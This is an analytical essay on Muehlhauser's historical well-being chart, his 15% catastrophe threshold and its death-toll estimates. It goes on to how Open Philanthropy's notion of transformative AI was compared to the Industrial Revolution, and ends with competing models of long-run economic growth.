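Muehlhauser concludes that if productivity and freedom were what mattered, the way to improve human life would be to fight for those two things. He excludes the period since the invention of nuclear weapons from this conclusion, because people can now destroy what they have gained. His third speculation is about how much destruction it would take to undo those gains.

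Muehlhauser considers a "reverse industrial revolution", an event that would return human well-being to roughly its pre-industrial level, or lower, within a century or two. He found nothing like it in recorded history. To judge how bad a catastrophe would have to be to cause one, he listed the deadliest events that lasted three decades or less. For wars and tyrannies, he started from Matthew White's *The Great Big Book of Horrible Things* and checked White's reasoning and main sources. He estimated the death tolls of pandemics himself.

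The table gives the main entries from his 2017 list as shares of world population. It sets them beside the ranges that his colleague Beckstead (2015) published in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*.

| Event | Years | Muehlhauser | Beckstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1345–1353 | 9.7% | 17–45% |
| Genghis Khan's conquests | 1206–1227 | 9.5% | – |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 5.6% | – |
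| Fall of the Xin dynasty, China | 9–24 | 5.3% | – |
| 1918 flu | 1918–1919 | 3.3% | 3–5% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 2.9% | 2–4% |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–544 | 2.7% | – |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 0.8% | 1–4% |

Muehlhauser's figure for the Black Death, 37.7 million deaths, is the geometric mean of two widely different estimates (the square root of their product). For the low estimate, he assumed that 25% of 75 million Europeans died, which is 18.8 million people. He added 2.1 million for Egypt, Syria and the rest of the Middle East and North Africa, and almost nobody for the rest of Asia, for a total of 20.9 million. For the high estimate, he assumed that 60% of 80 million Europeans died, or 48 million. He added 5 million for the Middle East and North Africa and 15 million for the rest of Asia, though he knew of no direct evidence for any deaths in the rest of Asia, for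 a total of 68.0 million.

The low and high estimates are about 5.4% and 17.5% of the world's population. Beckstead's much larger range comes from a death toll of 75 to 200 million, the same figures Muehlhauser found on Wikipedia in March 2017. Muehlhauser followed the academic citations for 200 million back to a 1988 *National Geographic* article about fleas, which gave no source and combined the deaths from three pandemics centuries apart. He was right to reject the figure, but his own high estimate is still almost twice his central one.

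The estimate for the Plague of Justinian is rougher still. On the advice of the historian Dionysios Stathakopoulos, Muehlhauser applied a plausible death rate for Constantinople, 20%, to the whole empire's population of 28 million. This gives 5.6 million deaths, which could be too high if the plague killed a smaller share of people in the countryside than in the crowded capital.

None of these events seems to have changed the long-run trends. The Second World War, the deadliest in absolute numbers, appears as a small kink in world population growth. Medieval disasters can't appear, because the annual figures for that period are interpolated between sparse estimates. Muehlhauser writes that populations typically recovered from such losses within a few decades, but Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a much slower recovery for England.

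A catastrophe could also have done lasting harm that no chart would show, by preventing a rise that was about to begin. Muehlhauser concedes the possibility but doubts that it happened. Industrialisation seems to have needed several conditions at once, and the ancient world had some of them without industrialising. Archimedes tested mathematical models by experiment, and Heron built a working steam engine. Muehlhauser is equally doubtful of the opposite theory, that the Black Death led to the Renaissance and eventually to industry, because it depends on a long chain of speculation.

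### How he arrived at 15%

Muehlhauser based his threshold on the period since industrialisation. He thought that the medieval disasters might say little about the present, because they struck a Malthusian world in which there was no rapid progress to interrupt. The worst loss since then was what he calls a "double catastrophe", the First World War and the flu that followed it, which killed 0.8% and 3.3% of humanity, or 4.1% together. It did not come close to ending the upward trend. He guessed that he should start to worry seriously at about four times that loss:

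4 × 4.1% = 16.4%, rounded to 15%

He in effect calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary", and nothing in the history favours four over three or six. The 4.1% is uncertain too. Muehlhauser assumed that the flu killed 60 million people. His source was Johnson and Mueller, who in 2002 counted 48.8 million deaths from published records and thought the true number could be as high as 100 million. An estimate from the 1920s was 21.5 million. With the same multiplier, the lowest of these figures would put the threshold at about 8% and the highest at about 25%.

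### When to worry and how much it would take

The two publications use the number differently. In the report, 15% is the death toll at which Muehlhauser would begin to worry about a reverse industrial revolution. In the post, he estimates that it would probably take that many deaths, "or even more", to knock civilisation off its upward path. The outcome has changed too, since a long stagnation would end the upward path without returning anyone to the living standards of 1700.

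The historical record supports the report's version much better. The world survived losing about 4% of its population once, and nearly 3% a generation later. This is decent evidence that losses of that size need not end progress, but it doesn't show whether the threshold is 6%, 15% or 60%. The best evidence for the post's version is the Black Death, which may have killed more than 15% of humanity by Muehlhauser's high estimate. But he had good reason to set it aside, because the Malthusian gain to survivors would be much smaller in a modern economy, which depends more on specialists and trade than on land.

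Beckstead had drawn a more cautious lesson from the same lack of precedent. He compares humanity to a sapling whose keeper has little experience with saplings and doesn't know how they grow. If the sapling lost 40% of its branches and survived, the keeper could not be confident that it would still become a great redwood. Similarly, nobody fully understands what caused the progress of the last few centuries, so nobody can be sure it would resume after hundreds of millions of deaths. Beckstead still guesses that recovery is significantly more likely than not, but he thinks the remaining risk is large enough to matter because such disasters are much more likely than extinction.

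Its size depends on whether modern progress was bound to happen. The historian David Christian told Beckstead that some very general features of industrialisation, such as the use of fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable once a species could pass on large amounts of knowledge. Mokyr told him that without Europe's unusual scientific culture, no country would have developed antibiotics or computers. The survivors of a catastrophe would probably industrialise again if Christian is right, but on Mokyr's view a disaster could end progress by destroying a culture, even if most people lived.

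This also makes the percentage of people killed a poor guide on its own. Beckstead imagines a catastrophe concentrated in the fairly small number of places that are strong in innovative science. Much research skill passes from teacher to student in person, so losing those places could stall science for decades, or end its culture and institutions. The same number of deaths spread evenly across the world might do much less lasting damage. Muehlhauser agrees that far fewer deaths could be enough, depending on who dies.

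Muehlhauser offers the 15% figure as slight reassurance about a biological disaster that killed 100 million people, which he puts at under 1% of the world's population. The share in 2017 was about 1.3%, based on the report's own figure of 1.1 billion people for 15%. The error makes little difference, because 1.3% is still less than a third of the loss in 1914–1919. His reassurance is reasonable for a disaster of that size, unless the deaths were unusually concentrated or the disaster led to something worse.

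His three-decade limit leaves out slower disasters, most importantly the depopulation of the Americas after the European conquest. Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that he excludes it because the deaths accumulated over centuries and estimates of the original population vary enormously. The limit makes events easier to compare, but it removes the clearest case of a catastrophe from which whole civilisations did not recover. The Aztec and Inca states disappeared, yet this barely shows in a curve of world averages. Because conquest accompanied the epidemics, the case can't show how many deaths alone would prevent recovery. It does show that disease and outside force together can prevent a society from recovering, over a period much longer than thirty years.

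Muehlhauser gives the example of global authoritarian rule, which could change the curves of well-being enough to count as transformative without killing a billion people. In Beckstead's account, an authoritarian regime might take hold while the world was weakened by a catastrophe, and advanced technology might then make its power permanent. Income and life expectancy could recover under such a regime while political freedom did not, so the two factors of the second speculation would no longer move together.

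## From the Industrial Revolution to transformative AI

Open Philanthropy was comparing AI's potential impact to that of the Industrial Revolution more than a year before Muehlhauser published his chart. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" in May of that year, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought a funder should ask whether anything in a given cause could compare with the most significant developments in history, and he expected the answer to be no for most causes. He considered AI an exception because the agricultural and industrial revolutions had both come largely from new technologies and ideas, which AI might itself produce.

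His rough definition of transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI would satisfy it by fitting any one of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
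- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It is a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is advanced enough to drive such a transition directly.

Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would produce an estimate of at least 1%. He relied mainly on recent progress in deep learning and on long discussions with three friends who were junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He used history mostly to argue that such a transition would have precedents. Two revolutions in about 10,000 years would by themselves suggest only a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period, so nearly all of the 10% had to come from evidence about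 AI.

The forecast uses the detailed definition, which is mostly about what AI can do, while Muehlhauser's chart illustrates the rough one, which is about what happens to the world. Karnofsky thought AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but he acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other. Anyone who combines the 10% forecast with the chart is therefore assuming that AI able to do most jobs would change human life on the scale the chart shows.

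### The cancer comparison and the 2019 note

Muehlhauser brought AI into his 2017 report to illustrate how much developments can differ in importance. A universal cure for cancer would add an estimated 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States. It would add less in the rest of the world, where more people die of other causes before they are old enough to get cancer. World life expectancy has risen by about 36 years since the pre-industrial era, roughly thirteen times the US gain from the cure. He also compared the cure with AI systems able to automate most human labour and with the prevention of a large-scale nuclear war. He judged the effects of both to be "very probably vastly greater" than those of the cure, though he had no precise estimates for either.

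Only the cancer side of this comparison is quantified. Still, his judgement about AI is plausible, because systems that could do most human work could presumably do most medical research, and might find a cure for cancer. Karnofsky had made a similar point in 2016, when he wrote that strong progress in AI could speed up almost every other development on his list of candidates, including advances in biology and cheap clean energy. How much the average person would gain is less certain, because it also depends on who receives the income the machines produce.

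Two years later, Muehlhauser (2019) reproduced the chart in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”* to show how large a change he meant. He wrote that most people misunderstood the 2016 definition when they first encountered it, partly because of the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. He pointed out that the change after the first Industrial Revolution was much larger than those associated with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions. He called the view that AI might bring such a change within decades "very contentious" and did not argue for it there.

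The chart can't support the part about the second and third industrial revolutions. In the income series he used, the world average was $195 in 1800, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. About 92% of the dollar increase came in the twentieth century, as electricity, cars and computers spread. The chart includes all of this growth under the first Industrial Revolution, so it can't show that the first was larger than its successors. It is better read as showing the whole modern transformation, which sets an even higher standard for AI.

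In a footnote, Muehlhauser distinguishes between an impact that has happened and one that is "locked in". He thought there was a decent chance that AI developments in the next few decades would more or less guarantee an impact on this scale, even if most of it came later. He suggests that the eventual effect of the Industrial Revolution may likewise have been all but certain by 1810, when little of it had reached ordinary people. This makes his claim more cautious but much harder to test. The six curves had barely moved by 1810, and historians still disagree about whether the rise was inevitable by then.

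### What the chart influenced

The chart's documented influence is on how Open Philanthropy explained its terms. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, written while Joe Biden was president-elect, Muehlhauser defines transformative AI as software that affects the world's trajectory at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. One of his funding priorities was research into which AI capabilities could have "industrial-revolution-scale impact". But he credits the definition to his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who adapted it from Karnofsky's, and he does not mention the chart.

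No grant is known to have been based on the chart. Open Philanthropy had already decided to make AI risk a major priority in 2016. Its later guide to its staff's writings on AI includes Karnofsky's 2016 essay but neither Muehlhauser's report nor his 2019 note. In the guide, Open Philanthropy also says that it has no "institutional view" on AI because its staff often disagree.

Outside the organisation, the chart spread mainly as a picture of history. Vox covered it in 2018, and the commentator Matthew Yglesias discussed it in 2021. *When you see human history, in a single graph, you can see* (2018) concluded that centuries of political and technological progress had barely changed average well-being. Bjork-James, writing as CarwilBJ, complained that Vox had not consulted any historians or anthropologists.

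Open Philanthropy has since moved away from comparing transformative AI to the Industrial Revolution. Its guide describes transformative AI as systems that could match or surpass human intelligence and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. Karnofsky had deliberately avoided requiring human-level intelligence, because he thought AI with a few very strong abilities could be transformative. Coefficient Giving's fund page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, describes AI as possibly "the most important technological development in human history" and does not mention the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser's note is still on the funder's website, under a notice that some of its content may be outdated.

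The funder's expectations about timing have also changed. Coefficient Giving now warns that transformative AI "may arrive soon". One of its teams works specifically on what to do if that happens within the next few years, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

### What "comparable" could mean

Neither Karnofsky nor Muehlhauser specifies how to compare the size of two transitions, and the result depends heavily on the method. The table shows how long it would take to repeat the 1800–2000 rise in average income, starting from the level of 2000. It assumes annual growth per person of either 2%, which is normal for a rich country, or 30%, which some forecasters think AI could bring.

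| What the new transition repeats | Income must grow | Years at 2% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same number of dollars | 2-fold | 34 | 3 |
| The same ratio, without credit for new goods | 8.5-fold | 108 | 8 |
| The same ratio, with credit for new goods | 33-fold | 177 | 13 |

If "comparable" means a rise of the same number of dollars, ordinary growth would repeat the Industrial Revolution in about a generation without AI. The chart's linear axis presents the change this way, but that standard is far too easy to meet. Requiring the same ratio is more demanding, but ordinary growth would still produce a 33-fold rise in only 177 years, less time than the original took.

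Speed would therefore set an AI transition apart. In a 2021 report, Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson found it plausible that growth in 2100 could be ten times the 2% that the richest economies have averaged since 1900. At 20% a year, income would rise 33-fold in 19 years. The original transformation took two centuries, which gave schools, laws and governments some time to adapt. Living through a change of the same size within two decades would be very different.

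Some of the six measures can't repeat their rise. The shares of people living in a democracy or above the extreme poverty line can't exceed 100%, so AI could only complete those rises or reverse them. Life expectancy has no fixed ceiling, but another 36-year rise would take the world average from 66 to about 102. That would probably require slowing ageing, since even curing cancer would add little.

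Energy capture and war-making capacity could grow many times over without necessarily making people better off. Autonomous weapons, for example, could sharply increase war-making capacity while making life more dangerous. Muehlhauser gives a more extreme example in his account of AI governance grants. Even narrow AI systems could have an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution if they automated key parts of American and Russian nuclear command and this led to an unintended large-scale war. An AI transition could therefore meet the chart's standard on some measures while bringing no progress, or even decline, on those that matter most to people.

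### A unique break or a long acceleration

The chart shows how large one past transition was, but not how likely another is. That likelihood depends partly on whether the Industrial Revolution was a unique break, one of a series of breaks, or a stage in a long acceleration. *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, explains that this matters for AI because a sharp departure from the trend would mean that new technologies can sometimes change the whole world economy by themselves. AI Impacts has no considered view on whether the Industrial Revolution was such a departure, though its own very crude graph puts it almost exactly on trend.

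The economist Robin Hanson sees a series of breaks. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest figures, and modelled two million years of history as three "growth modes", each with its own steady rate. In the version he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. Growth therefore became about 246 times faster with farming and 144 times faster with industry. If another mode brought a similar speed-up, output would double every one to two weeks:

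6.3 years ÷ 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

6.3 years ÷ 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision is misleading because the estimate is based on a handful of past transitions. He used the same model to estimate that the next mode would begin in 1976 or 1996, but both dates had passed by the time he revised the paper in 2000. The model also treats the shift to industry as unfinished, with growth still rising toward a doubling every 6.3 years, or almost 12% a year. But world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, growing less than 4% a year.

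The alternative is that growth has been speeding up all along. A simple equation for this is

g = s · Y^B

Here g is the growth rate of the world economy, Y is its size, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If B is greater than zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output reaches infinity after 1 / (B · g) years. AI Impacts estimates that each doubling of the economy multiplies the amount it adds per year by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, which puts B between 0.5 and 0.75. With B at 0.5, an economy growing by 1% a year would reach infinity in 200 years, and one growing by 3% would reach it in 67.

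*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written at Open Philanthropy, fits a model of this kind, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. The result looks very different from Muehlhauser's chart. On suitably stretched axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples" on a long climb. The model's median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but takes it as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow explosively or collapse. When he let growth use up natural resources in a related model, the explosion turned into a crash.

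Roodman also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was just a random fluctuation in long-run growth. He used data up to 1700 to simulate many possible paths for later output, and actual output in 1820 was in the top 5% of them. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high given what came before. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, by contrast, growth has been slower than his model predicts.

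The acceleration comes from a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history higher output supported more people. The loop weakened when richer families began having fewer children, and world population growth has halved since its peak in 1968. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson argues that this explains why growth has not sped up since 1880. New ideas become harder to find, so keeping growth steady takes a growing population of researchers. AI that could do research could restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more computers much faster than it can raise more scientists.

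Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that there was a long acceleration. He found that Michael Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE, on which much of this work relies, seem to go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly increased around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the data at least as well, and gives less reason to expect another explosion in growth.

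In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are probably too unreliable to use. But he argued that steady acceleration is the simpler theory and fits the better data since 1500 much more closely than a few fixed growth rates do. He is right about the recent centuries, at least until growth levelled off in the twentieth. For earlier periods, the data can't show which theory is right. Hanson's and Roodman's results both depend on the same kind of rough population estimates, so they are not independent.

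Muehlhauser's chart can't show when growth began to speed up either. In *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, he notes that a sharp jump between 1800 and 1870 remains on a logarithmic scale. But he charts income per person, whereas Hanson, Roodman and Garfinkel discuss total output. In a Malthusian world, total output can accelerate for thousands of years while income per person stays flat. The jump in his chart could therefore mark when output began to grow faster than population, even if output growth had started speeding up earlier.

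In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his personal blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that even if the acceleration is an illusion, a series of growth modes would still make another jump plausible, though his case would be somewhat weaker. He relies more on economic theory, since most standard growth models imply explosive growth if machines can do all research and production. Theory is a better basis for expecting a transition than the shape of the historical curve, but it depends on automation being nearly complete. A unique break would offer the least support, because the more exceptional the Industrial Revolution was, the less we can learn from history about the chance of a second one.

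### The comparison in 2026

Writers on AI still often measure its expected impact against the Industrial Revolution. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to this kind of forecast the same month in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect the economic effects to take decades, because people and institutions adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves quickly. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so calling AI normal does not mean they expect its effects to be small. The two sides disagree at least as much about how fast the change will come as about how large it will eventually be.

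World growth figures do not yet show an acceleration. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3.2% that year and 3.1% in 2026, slightly below the average for 2000 to 2019. This is evidence against an explosion already under way, but only weak evidence against a later one, as Christiano explained in his reply to Garfinkel. Suppose an automated part of the economy doubles every year or two. When it makes up 1% of the total, it adds only about half a percentage point to annual growth, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. By the time it reaches 10%, it adds about five points. On those assumptions, its effect would go from barely visible to obvious in three to seven years.

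Karnofsky's 2016 forecast has ten years left. People still do most of the world's paid work, but his detailed definition depends on what AI can do, not on how much of it employers have adopted, so AI could meet it well before economic growth sped up. Davidson's models imply that growth would start to speed up before automation was complete if automation advanced faster than it has in the past.
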